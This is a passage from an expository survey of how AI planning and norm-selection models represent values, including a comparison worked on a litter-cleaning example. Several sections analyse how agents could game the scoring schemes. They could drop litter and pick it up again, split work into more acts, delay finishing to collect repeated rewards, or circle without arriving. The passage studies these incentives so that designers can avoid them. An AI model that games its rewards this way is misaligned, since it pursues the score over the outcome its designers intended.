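The minimums don't help by themselves. If the agent accepts both "the door is unlocked" and "nobody is home", it may bring about each of them in turn. Wyner and colleagues' definitions allow the designer to add a fact that combines the two, but then unlocking the door produces the combined fact only if the house is empty, and leaving the house produces it only if the door is unlocked. In basic STRIPS an action always has the same effects, so the designer needs two versions of each action. An action whose result depends on ten other facts in this way may need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, and much of the saving from scoring facts once is lost.

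Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, avoid this by writing each value as a logical formula about the whole course of a plan. The value of keeping the house secure could be:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\text{unlocked} \wedge \text{away})$$

The symbol $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on", so the formula requires that the door is never unlocked while everybody is away. The program checks the formula against the sequence of states that the plan produces, so the actions need no extra versions.

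The formula also covers what happens during a plan. If a robot leaves the house unlocked for an hour and locks it before the family returns, a score for the final state doesn't reflect the danger. The do-no-harm principle doesn't rule out this plan either, since it forbids only bad facts that still hold at the end. Wyner and colleagues' condition can be too strict, because it applies to every action separately. It forbids a surgical robot for which "the patient has an open wound" is unacceptable from making an incision, even if the robot will close the wound at the next step.

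Grandi and colleagues sort the formulas into levels of priority and compare two plans on the highest level where they differ, without adding scores. In one version, a plan is better if it satisfies every formula on that level that the other plan satisfies and at least one more. In another, the better plan is the one that satisfies more formulas on that level. Neither version needs a common unit across levels, though counting treats all formulas on the same level as equally important. A plan either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so leaving an empty house unlocked for a minute counts the same as leaving it unlocked for a week, unless the designer adds formulas for longer lapses.

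## Actions judged directly, weighted and summed, 2017 to 2023

A designer can also score the action itself, ignoring both states and facts. People do this when they call it uncivil to kick rubbish about, regardless of where it lands. This approach comes from work on how to choose the norms a society should adopt, a problem Sierra and colleagues also addressed. Part of the motivation was the number of candidate norms. Madrid's website for citizens' proposals, for example, listed more than two thousand proposals around 2017. The researchers wanted a program that would pick the best set of norms without conflicts or duplicates.

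### Norms that simply support a value

Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, use the example of border control at an airport, with five candidate norms:

- Cross: all passengers may cross the border without further formalities.
- Register: all passengers must register their passports.
- Form: all passengers must fill in a form.
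- Locals' form: local passengers must fill in the form.
- Visitors' form: foreign passengers must fill in the form.

The norm Cross conflicts with both Register and Form. Register and Form are substitutes, because either would show who is crossing. Form makes the two narrower form norms redundant. A set of norms is sound if it contains no conflicts and no redundancy.

In this model a norm either supports a value or doesn't, so there are no degrees of support and no negative scores. Cross supports free movement, and the other four norms support safety. Society ranks the values strictly, and the program turns the ranking into weights. The lowest value gets 1, and every other value gets 1 more than the sum of the weights below it, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's score is the total weight of the values it supports, and a set's score is the sum of its norms' scores.

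If free movement ranks above safety, the best sound sets pair Cross with either Locals' form or Visitors' form, and each set scores 3. Both sets are odd, because everyone could cross without formalities but some passengers would still have to fill in a form. The form norm is included because it adds 1 for safety and the model subtracts nothing for restricting movement. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that adding a norm to a set always raises the score in their model.

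Doubling the weights ensures that a norm supporting only the top value outscores a norm supporting all the others together, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. It doesn't ensure this for sets of norms. Three compatible safety norms would outscore a single norm for free movement by 3 to 2, even though society ranks free movement first.

The full model combines this score with two others, one for how many candidate norms the set represents and one for how little the set costs. In one variant, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues raise the cost of Cross from 0 to 6 because unchecked borders might cause political problems with neighbouring countries. They therefore measure political problems in the same unit as financial costs such as processing forms.

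### Minus signs and random weights

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) replaces support with a rate from −1 to 1 for each norm and value. In the border example, Cross now has a rate of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the other four norms have the opposite rates. Society may also leave some values unranked against each other. The weight of a value is the sum of the weights of the values ranked immediately below it, plus a random number between 0 and 1, which makes ties unlikely. Safety has weight $\epsilon_2$ and free movement has weight $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the random numbers.

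Cross scores $(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2) - \epsilon_2 = \epsilon_1$, while each of the other norms scores $-\epsilon_1$. Cross alone should therefore win, because adding a form norm would reduce the total to 0. But Serramia and colleagues report the same two pairs as in 2017. Their printed objective divides value scores by the total for all five norms to make them comparable with costs. That total could never be negative in 2017, but here it is $-3\epsilon_1$, so dividing by it reverses the order. Taken literally, the program would instead choose Register with one of the narrower form norms, which is the worst sound set for a society that puts free movement first.

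Standard optimisation software can maximise the sum, which is a practical advantage. In the 2018 tests with random links between norms and values, solving a typical problem took about 7 seconds for 1,000 norms and under four minutes for 5,000.

### Judging an action and its omission

The 2018 model takes the rates as given. Serramia Amoros's doctoral thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), derives them from judgements of the actions that the norms regulate. Serramia and colleagues published a revised version in 2023. They argue from the ethics literature that whether a norm promotes a value depends on how the norm regulates an action and on how good or bad the action is with respect to that value.

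Each value $v$ has two judgement functions. The number $\alpha^+_v(a)$ says how praiseworthy it is to perform action $a$, and $\alpha^-_v(a)$ says how praiseworthy it is not to perform it. Both lie between −1 and 1, and negative numbers mean that the conduct is blameworthy. They must satisfy this condition:

$$\alpha^+_v(a)\cdot\alpha^-_v(a) \le 0$$

The same value therefore can't praise both performing an action and skipping it, or blame both. Otherwise the two numbers are independent. The 2023 scores for the rubbish example make use of this:

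| Action | Civility, if performed | Civility, if skipped | Timeliness, if performed | Timeliness, if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up what blocks the way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean up everything in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick the rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Cleaning up is civil, but leaving the rubbish isn't uncivil, because the rubbish isn't the agent's. An action in this model includes the situation in which the agent performs it. In the thesis's example, smoking is worse for public health in a hospital than at home, so a designer would list these as two actions.

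The condition on signs prevents a designer from giving negative scores for the same value to both doing an action and not doing it. In the trolley problem, a designer might want to score pulling the lever at −0.2 for life and leaving it alone at −1. Instead, the designer has to score each option relative to the other, for example at 0.4 and −0.4.

Skipping an action is also hard to score, because it doesn't determine what the agent does instead. Skipping the kick scores −1 for timeliness, presumably because the agent stays stuck or stops to clean up. Skipping the cleaning scores 0.5 for timeliness, which suggests that the agent gets past the rubbish some other way. If it does so by kicking the rubbish aside, skipping the cleaning should score below 0 for civility, but it scores 0.

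### From judgements to norms

Serramia and colleagues require that obliging or permitting a praiseworthy action never demotes the value, and that prohibiting it never promotes it. The reverse must hold for a blameworthy action, and obliging such an action must be at least as bad as permitting it. Many functions satisfy these requirements. They propose a linear one, in which $\pi(v,n)$ is the degree to which norm $n$ promotes value $v$:

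$$\pi(v,n) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a)-\alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } a\\[2ex] \lambda\cdot\dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a)-\alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ permits } a\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha^-_v(a)-\alpha^+_v(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits } a \end{cases}$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions don't count at all, and at 1 they count as much as obligations.

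The function uses only the difference between the two judgements, so it loses some of the information the designer supplied. An action that scores 0.8 for performing it and 0 for skipping it is admirable but optional. One that scores 0.4 and −0.4 is less admirable, but skipping it is wrong. Under the function, obliging either action promotes the value by the same amount, 0.4.

The function also makes it difficult to recommend an action without requiring it. Permitting an action promotes every value $\lambda$ times as much as obliging it, so its weighted total is also $\lambda$ times as large. If both norms are candidates, $\lambda$ is below 1 and the total is positive, the obligation always scores higher than the permission.

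Serramia Amoros discusses this problem using the example of giving to charity. Giving is praiseworthy, but not giving is roughly neutral. Philosophers call such actions supererogatory, meaning good beyond what duty requires. The thesis offers a second function for them, which multiplies how much an obligation promotes a value by how blameworthy it is to skip the action. If giving scores 1 and not giving scores 0, obliging people to give promotes solidarity by 0, while permitting it promotes solidarity by $\lambda/2$. The 2023 paper has only the linear function.

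### The rubbish example in numbers

To combine values, Serramia and colleagues again turn a ranking into weights, which they call relevance:

$$r(v) = 1 + \sum_{\text{ranks below } v} r$$

Values that share a rank have the same weight, and each lower rank counts once in the sum. For strictly ranked values, the weights are again 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The alignment score of a set of norms is the sum of its members' scores, and a single norm $n$ scores:

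$$va(\{n\}) = \sum_{v} r(v)\,\pi(v,n)$$

The ranking puts civility above timeliness, so the weights are 2 and 1. There are three candidate norms, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up what blocks their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up everything in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 |

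The program chooses the best set by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each norm $n_i$ has a variable $x_i$, which is 1 if the program selects the norm and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\max \sum_i x_i\cdot va(\{n_i\}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i + x_j \le 1$$

The constraint applies to every pair of norms that conflict and every pair in which one makes the other redundant. Here it applies to all three pairs, so the program can select at most one norm. It selects the duty to clean up what blocks the way. Selecting no norm was also allowed and would have scored 0.

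The result depends on which norms are on the list. The score for prohibiting an action is always the negative of the score for obliging it, so a ban on kicking rubbish aside would promote civility by 1 and demote timeliness by 1, for a weighted score of 1. That is more than three times the winning score, but the ban can't win because it isn't on the list.

The function for supererogatory actions would also change the result. Leaving rubbish on the ground scores 0 for civility, so the two duties to clean up would get no credit for it, and their scores would drop to −0.5 and −1. The permission to kick would still score below 0, so the program would adopt no norm. If the list included a permission to clean up what blocks the way, that permission would have the highest score, $0.3\lambda$.

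### One ranking, three different norms

Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no universal relevance function". They require only that higher-ranked values get larger weights and that tied values get equal ones, so many other weights fit a ranking of civility above timeliness. The following arithmetic uses their scores but isn't in their paper. If timeliness keeps a weight of 1 and civility has weight $w$, the duty to clean up what blocks the way scores $0.4w - 0.5$, the duty to clean up everything in sight scores $0.5w - 1$, and the permission to kick scores $1 - w$.

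| Weight of civility | Must clean what blocks the way | Must clean everything in sight | May kick | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.06 | −0.45 | −0.1 | No norm |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | Clean what blocks the way |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1 | −3 | Clean what blocks the way |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3 | −7 | Clean everything in sight |

If the weight of civility is between 1 and 1.25, all three norms score below zero and the best choice is to adopt none. Between 1.25 and 5, the best choice is the duty to clean up what blocks the way, and above 5 it is the duty to clean up everything in sight. All of these weights express the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine which norm to adopt.

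With the random weights from 2018, the program's choice of norm would depend on chance. If each random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the program would adopt no norm one time in eight, require agents to clean up what blocks their way six times in eight, and require them to clean up everything in sight one time in eight.

The 2023 rule lets irrelevant values affect the outcome. Suppose the society also values privacy and tradition, ranked in that order between civility and timeliness. None of the three norms affects either value, yet adding them raises the weight of civility from 2 to 8. The litter rules then become stricter, and agents must clean up all litter in sight.

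Ties also weaken the protection that doubling gives to higher values. If three values share the lowest rank, each has weight 1 and the value above them has weight 2. A norm that fully promotes all three would then outscore one that fully promotes only the higher value.

A society that uses timeliness only to break ties on civility would choose the duty to clean up everything in sight, which promotes civility most. With weights of 2 and 1, the loss of timeliness cancels the gain in civility, so that duty scores 0. Serramia Amoros also develops methods that use rankings to select norms without converting the rankings into weights.

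Changing the judgements can have the same effect as changing the weights. If cleaning up everything in sight scored −0.6 for timeliness instead of −1, and skipping it scored 0.6, the duty to clean up would score 0.4 and win with the original weights. Serramia and colleagues give their figures only to illustrate what the judgements might be.

### More norms, higher scores

Negative scores fix part of the problem with the 2017 model, because adding a bad norm to a set now lowers the total. But every norm with a positive score still raises it, so two moderately good norms can outscore one better norm.

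This happens in the thesis, with slightly different actions and scores. An agent can take rubbish to a bin, throw it aside, or throw it aside after checking that nobody is nearby. The table gives some of the scores when civility has a weight of 2, timeliness a weight of 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the function for supererogatory actions applies.

| Norms | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Agents may take rubbish to a bin | 0.25 |
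| Agents may not throw rubbish aside | 0.6 |
| Agents may throw rubbish aside when nobody is nearby | 0.65 |
| Agents may take rubbish to a bin and may not throw it aside | 0.85 |

Permission to throw rubbish aside when nobody is nearby has the highest score of any single norm, but it loses to the ban on throwing because the ban gains 0.25 from a second norm. The permissions to throw rubbish aside and to use a bin would together score 0.9, but Serramia Amoros treats permissions as conflicting when the agent can't perform both actions at once. This is odd, because a traveller may be permitted to take either the train or the plane without being able to take both.

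The ranking again leaves the choice open. By the same kind of calculation, permission to throw rubbish aside when nobody is nearby would be chosen if civility had a weight between 1 and about 1.76. The thesis also gives results for two other rankings. If timeliness ranks first, agents must throw the rubbish aside, even if it hits someone. If the values rank equally, agents may throw it aside when nobody is nearby.

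A lawmaker could also raise a score by splitting a norm. For example, one norm could require agents to clean up what blocks their way on weekdays, and another could require it at weekends. With the 2023 judgements and weights, each scores 0.3 and the two together score 0.6, although agents have the same duties as under the original norm. If civility had a weight of 8, the two norms would total 5.4, while the duty to clean up everything in sight would score 3.

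The 2017 and 2018 programs partly prevent this. If a general norm is on the list, they can't select all of the narrower norms it covers. The 2023 program checks only pairs of norms, so it could select both halves. The problem arises because the scores don't depend on how often a norm applies. A duty that arises every day counts the same as one that arises once a year if the judgements are equal. Sierra and colleagues' method avoids this by averaging over changes of state, so adding or splitting norms doesn't by itself add to the score.

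### Religion and permissiveness in three countries

Serramia and colleagues also apply the 2023 model to data from the European Values Study, a survey that has asked Europeans about their values every nine years since 1981. They use answers from 2017 to decide whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and divorce "when justified". The two values are religion and permissiveness.

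In each country, the weight of religion is the share of respondents who consider religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness is the remaining share. These weights replace the rule of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

The judgements come from two other questions, on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. Serramia and colleagues convert the answers to a scale from −1 to 1. They treat religious respondents' answers as the judgement of religion and other respondents' answers as the judgement of permissiveness. They also assume that skipping an action scores the opposite of performing it, and they set $\lambda$ to 1.

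| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Religion's judgement of adoption | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of adoption | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Religion's judgement of divorce | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of divorce | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
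| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

For Sweden, permitting adoption scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61, or 0.56. Prohibiting an action has the same score as permitting it, with the opposite sign. The program therefore recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Since the norm concerns justified divorce, Albania would prohibit divorce even when it is justified.

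Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values isn't enough without judgements of how far actions promote or demote those values. Permissiveness ranks first in both Sweden and the Czech Republic, but religious respondents in the two countries disagree about adoption. Religious Swedes also judge both actions studied more favourably than non-religious Albanians do.

That last comparison also suggests that the figures measure the opinions of two groups of people more than the requirements of two values. Each group's weight is its share of the sample, so the weighted sum is the average answer of the whole sample. Apart from rounding and missing answers, the program therefore permits an action if the average answer is on the favourable side of the scale, and grouping the respondents by something other than religion would not change its recommendations.

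The choice of weights could affect only one of the six decisions, adoption in the Czech Republic. Both groups lean the same way on both questions in Sweden and Albania, and on divorce in the Czech Republic, so no positive weights would change those outcomes. The two groups disagree on Czech adoption, and the program would prohibit it if religion had more than about 1.33 times the weight of permissiveness. The rule of 1 and 2 would therefore also permit adoption if permissiveness ranked first, but prohibit it if religion did.

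The case also depends on leaving obligations off the list, which Serramia and colleagues do because obligations don't seem to be reasonable candidates. With $\lambda$ at 1, a duty for homosexual couples in Sweden to adopt would score 0.56, the same as permission to adopt. With any smaller $\lambda$, the duty would score higher. The survey doesn't support such a duty, since people can think homosexual couples make good parents without thinking they must adopt. Similarly, someone can think divorce is rarely justified and still want it to be legal.

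Serramia and colleagues describe the case as an illustration of their method and say its assumptions could change. They call their approach inherently utilitarian and accept that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. In this case, the sum lets a large group outvote a small group on a question that mainly affects the small group. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the same survey to combine different value systems into one. The designer can choose between principles that range from maximum utility to maximum fairness.

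## The formalisations compared on one example

Researchers illustrate the three formalisations with different cases, so their scores are hard to compare. An invented case makes this easier. A street has four sections with one piece of litter in each. An agent removes the pieces one at a time, and a model scores each step for civility in one of three ways:

- State change: the clean share of the street after the step minus the clean share before it.
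- Postcondition: 1 if "the street is clean" holds after the step, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Action judgement: 0.8 for each act of cleaning, and 0 for anything else.

The score of 0.8 comes from Serramia and colleagues, who assign it to cleaning up rubbish that blocks the agent's way. They use such scores to choose norms, so adding them up over a series of acts is an extra assumption. The postcondition score also requires an extra assumption. Wyner and colleagues only compare facts with minimums, so a designer who wants a total has to decide how often a fact counts. In this example, it counts after every step, whatever the agent did.

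The table gives the totals for five cases of four steps each.

| What happens | State change | Postcondition | Action judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent removes all four pieces | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| The agent removes three pieces, then stands still | 0.75 | 0 | 2.4 |
| The street is clean and the agent stands still | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The street is clean, and the agent twice drops a piece and picks it up | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
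| The street has four pieces of litter and the agent stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Partial progress

Only the postcondition gives no credit for partial progress, so an agent with time to remove only three pieces has no reason to start. It also has no reason to stop littering once one piece is on the ground, because three more pieces leave the score at 0. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which studies how to discourage agents from causing unintended damage, lists a similar insensitivity to magnitude among the bad incentives a poorly chosen measure can create. Adding facts for intermediate amounts of litter would help, but with enough of them the score becomes the clean share again.

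The total of 3.2 depends on how the designer divides the work into acts. An agent that collects all four pieces in one armful performs one act and scores 0.8. Serramia and colleagues also have an action of cleaning up everything in sight, which scores 1 for civility. The same clean street can therefore score 0.8, 1 or 3.2. An agent that maximised the total would carry the pieces one by one, and might tear a newspaper in half to score 1.6. Under the state-change score, it would score 1 for the whole street however it did the work.

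The clean share treats every piece alike, though the first may matter more than the last. Wyner and colleagues object to plus and minus labels on transitions because the labels don't reflect whether a value is already satisfied. Their example is that one beer can promote happiness while eight bring a hangover. This objection doesn't apply to every state-change formula. If the street's score is 1 − (n/4)², where n is the number of pieces left, the four removals score about 0.44, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.06, which still total 1.

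### A street that was clean already

If the street is clean from the start, the agent that stands still gets 4 from the postcondition and nothing from the other two scores. Whether it should get the 4 depends on what the designer wants. Scoring the postcondition at every step gives an agent a reason to clean early and keep the street clean. In a task of ten steps, an agent that cleans during the first four steps scores 7, while one that cleans during the last four steps scores 1. But the agent also gets credit when the street is clean because of other people.

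Rewarding an agent at every step can also keep it from finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings. Suppose the agent may stay on the street for up to twenty steps, and going home ends the task. Its total reward is 1 if it leaves as soon as the street is clean and 17 if it stays for all twenty steps. Giving the reward only once, the first time the street is clean, removes this incentive. However, the model must then record that the reward has been given, and the agent loses nothing if it litters the street afterwards.

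An agent that sweeps the clean street earns nothing under the state-change score. It also earns nothing under Serramia and colleagues' formalisation, where cleaning requires rubbish in front of the agent. If the designer left out this requirement and scored every stroke of the broom, four strokes would earn 3.2 without changing the street.

### Dropping litter and picking it up again

An agent can also create a problem and then solve it. Under the state-change score, dropping a piece of litter on a clean street scores −0.25 and picking it up scores +0.25, so the agent gains nothing however often it repeats this.

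Under the action judgement, each round of littering and cleaning earns 0.8, because dropping litter isn't on the list of scored actions. Averaging the score per step doesn't help, since the agent still averages 0.4 this way and 0 by standing still. The designer can score dropping litter at −1, so that each round loses 0.2. But the agent may have other ways to produce litter, such as overfilling a bin until the wind empties it, and the designer has to think of them all.

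The postcondition formalisation scores 1 for each round of littering and cleaning, and this total also grows without limit. Standing still on the clean street scores 2 in the same time, so this agent has no reason to litter. A designer who doesn't want to reward an idle agent might add 1 only when a step makes the street clean. Standing still then scores 0 and each round scores 1, which gives the agent a reason to litter. To prevent this, the designer can also subtract 1 whenever a step makes a clean street no longer clean. The result is a state-change formalisation in which a clean street has value 1 and any other street has value 0.

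The same problem is well known in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards for its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball, which learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent rewarded for moving closer to its destination may run in circles and never arrive.

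Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to rewards that don't have the following form:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives each state a score, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it waits. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which behaviour is best. Without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may change it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares $\Phi$ to a landscape and notes that no round trip through the states yields a net benefit. With $\gamma = 1$, the added reward is the difference between the two states' scores, so its total along a path depends only on the path's endpoints.

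Designers use such rewards to help an agent learn a task faster without changing what it ends up doing. The guarantee is less useful for values, because a value should change what the agent ends up doing. Suppose a task never ends, the discount factor is 0.9 and a street has one piece of litter left, so that its clean share is 0.75. An agent that removes the piece gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.75 = 0.15, and then 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at every later step. An agent that never removes it gets 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.075 at every step. After discounting, both totals are −0.75, so cleaning doesn't improve the agent's score.

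The plain difference in clean share gives 0.25 to the agent that cleans and 0 to the one that doesn't. With discounting, picking up the last piece and dropping it again yields a net gain of 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025, but the agent scores more if it leaves the street clean. A designer who wants the agent to care about the street should therefore use the plain difference, or set a fixed end to the task so that the final state counts.

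A state-change score based on proportions can still reward loops, as Sierra and colleagues' formula for own gain can. If each change is scored as a proportion of the larger of the amounts of litter before and after it, removing four pieces one at a time adds 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.08. Tipping all four back onto the street at once subtracts only 1, so each round adds about 1.08.

Sierra and colleagues also suggest considering the variance of the scores, since someone might prefer a steady improvement to one that fluctuates. On a clean street, an agent that keeps dropping a piece of litter and picking it up has the same average score as one that stands still, but a variance of 0.0625 instead of 0. A penalty for variance would make littering score worse than standing still.

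### Doing nothing

If the agent ignores the four pieces of litter, all three scores are 0. The state-change score is 0 because nothing changed, and the action judgement is 0 because skipping the cleaning scores 0 for civility.

Leaving litter on the street is different for a street cleaner on duty than for a passer-by, even though the street ends up the same. The designer can represent this difference in the action judgement by keeping the cleaner's score for removing a piece at 0.8 and setting the score for leaving it to −0.5.

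The designer must then decide when an omission occurs. If every piece left on the ground counts at every step, an agent that removes one piece per step scores 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 in the first step, because it leaves three pieces behind. After four steps it has cleaned the whole street, with a total score of 0.2. An agent that stood still for those four steps would score −8. If omissions count only when the agent leaves the street, the first agent scores 3.2 and the second −2.

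A postcondition can penalise an idle agent too if the designer gives "there is litter on the street" a negative score. But the passer-by and the cleaner then get the same penalty, unless the state also records whose job it is to clean.

If wind blows four pieces of litter onto a clean street while the agent stands still, the state-change total is −1, the same as if the agent had dropped them. The postcondition gives 0 in both cases. Only the action judgement distinguishes the two cases, provided that dropping litter has a negative score.

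The designer can make the state-change score distinguish them by comparing the new state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The score then doesn't penalise the agent for the wind, but it doesn't penalise any omission either, because it is comparing doing nothing with doing nothing. To register the cleaner's omission, the designer has to compare the street with how a dutiful cleaner would have left it, which brings a judgement about duty into a formalisation based on states.

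*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes another problem with "doing nothing" as the standard of comparison. The agent isn't penalised for side effects that would also have occurred if it had done nothing. For example, a cleaning cart might shed litter from a torn bag as it rolls. If "doing nothing" means letting the cart roll on, the model doesn't penalise the litter. For a vehicle, the paper suggests "following the road" as a better standard, but says that such standards are hard to define independently of the task.

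### Two agents

Suppose that two agents remove two pieces each. Sierra and colleagues assume that all agents share one state of the world, and they score changes to it regardless of who caused them. Every agent who cares about the clean share therefore gets 1, including a third agent who only watched. This scoring is reasonable for measuring whether a norm serves people's values, but not for deciding who deserves credit.

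To divide the credit, the designer has to assign each change to the agent that caused it. If the agents take turns, each gets 0.5. If they each remove a piece at the same moment, the clean share rises by 0.5. It would have risen by 0.25 if only one of them had acted, so each gets credit for the difference of 0.25.

The same method works badly for the postcondition. If the agents take turns, whoever removes the last piece gets 1, even if the other agent removed the first three. If they remove the last two pieces at the same time, each can claim the full 1, because the street would have stayed littered if either had not acted.

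Wyner and colleagues' minimums also affect whether the agents may work together at all. Their basic intuition is that two agents can cooperate if both find every fact in the intermediate and final states acceptable. If both find "there is litter on the street" unacceptable, this condition fails after the first, second and third removals, even though both want the street clean. Wyner and colleagues say the topic needs more discussion.

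The action judgement handles the shared work most simply. Each working agent gets 1.6 and an idle agent gets 0. It needs an extra rule only for a joint act, such as carrying a mattress that neither agent could lift alone. The designer then has to decide whether each agent gets 0.8 or they share the 0.8.

### Weights come afterwards

None of the three scores includes a weight for civility. How a model obtains an impact is a separate choice from how it combines that impact with impacts on other values. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar present both quantitative and qualitative methods for selecting norms. A designer could likewise use any of the three civility scores in a weighted sum or in a ranking that considers civility first.

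The same weights can still lead to different decisions. Suppose removing each piece of litter also reduces timeliness by 0.2, or by 0.8 for all four pieces. The table gives the weighted totals for removing all four, where leaving the street alone is worth 0.

| Weights | State change | Postcondition | Action judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility 2, timeliness 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Civility 1, timeliness 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

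If timeliness has twice the weight of civility, the first two agents leave the litter and the third cleans the street. The third agent gives civility the same weight as the others do, but its score for a clean street is 3.2 times as large. Dividing its weight for civility by 3.2 would make its totals equal to the state-change totals, even after one, two or three pieces, but would not remove the reward for dropping litter and picking it up again.

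With a ranking that uses timeliness only to break ties on civility, all three agents clean the street if they have time for all four pieces. If they have time for only three, the first and third agents remove three. The postcondition agent removes none, because all its options score 0 on civility and timeliness breaks the tie.

A single model can also use several sources of impact. *The Vacuum World*, a teaching program about a robot vacuum cleaner, describes its score as 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, −1 for each step and −1,000 if the robot doesn't return home. The program computes the first part from the state, by counting the dirt inside the robot, although the description suggests that it scores acts. If the robot could release dirt and vacuum it up again, each two-step round would earn 98 points under the description but lose 2 in the program. Returning home is a postcondition.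 The weights make a failure to return as bad as ten missed pieces of dirt, and the designer could change them without changing how the program detects missed dirt or a failure to return.

### Which values each formalisation suits

Civility could fit any of the three formalisations, depending on what people mean by it. If they mean how tidy the street is, the amount of litter matters, so a state-change score is suitable, as it is for other values whose outcomes vary by amount, such as equality of income. If they mean that a wheelchair user can get through, one obstacle may be as bad as four, and a postcondition expresses this threshold better. If they mean that people shouldn't drop litter, even on a street that someone else will sweep, they are describing a duty. An action judgement suits duties, including honesty and keeping promises.

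| | State change | Postcondition | Action judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs as input | A formula for each value that compares two states | A score for each relevant fact and value, and a rule for when the fact counts | Scores for performing and skipping each action, and a rule for what counts as one act or omission |
| Can express | Partial progress, setbacks and diminishing returns | Thresholds and, if the fact counts at every step, keeping a good state | Duties, omissions and the difference between causing harm and allowing it |
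| Where it misleads | Treats litter from the wind like litter the agent dropped; some formulas reward loops | Ignores partial progress; may pay an idle agent or reward making a fact false and true again | Rewards splitting work into more acts, and creating problems in order to solve them |
| Credit for shared work | Needs a rule for who caused each change | May go entirely to whoever acts last | Goes to each agent for its own acts |
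| Suits | Outcomes that come in amounts | Thresholds | Duties |

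## Why a common scale is assumed, and the case against it

The weighted totals for cleaning the street assume that civility and timeliness share a unit. Comparability is a weaker assumption because it requires a ranking but no unit. Most arguments for a common scale support only comparability, and some arguments against a common scale do not apply to comparability.

### Outcomes and best actions

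The shortest argument for assuming a common scale comes from Sierra and colleagues, who remark that judging values by outcomes eventually commits them to commensurable values. They don't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. An outcome is a whole state of the world, which might include both a cleaner street and a later arrival for the agent. An agent that judges actions by their outcomes must judge both changes together.

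In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz (2022) agree that conventional consequentialism gives no guidance when neither of two outcomes is better and they aren't equally good. They think the problem is just as serious for anyone who believes that people should do what they have most reason to do, because the reasons for one act may also be neither stronger than, weaker than, nor as strong as the reasons for another.

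But this argument supports ranking outcomes, not measuring values in a common unit. An agent that uses timeliness only to break ties on civility also judges actions entirely by their outcomes, and it needs no common unit for the two values.

Another argument is that an agent can't pick the best action unless it can rank all of them. The best action is at least as good as every alternative, so if kicking the rubbish to the kerb and carrying it to a bin are incomparable, neither is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "optimization" for the view that only a best option justifies a choice. Amartya Sen's alternative, maximization, requires only that the chosen option is not worse than any other. If kicking the rubbish into a playground is worse than kicking it to the kerb, maximization rules out the playground and permits either of the other actions.

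A program that follows Sen's rule can always choose an action, provided that the list of actions is finite and "better than" has no cycles. It can start with any action and keep moving to a better one until no action on the list is better. However, its final choice may be arbitrary.

### Money pumps

Arbitrary choices can add up to a loss. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off.

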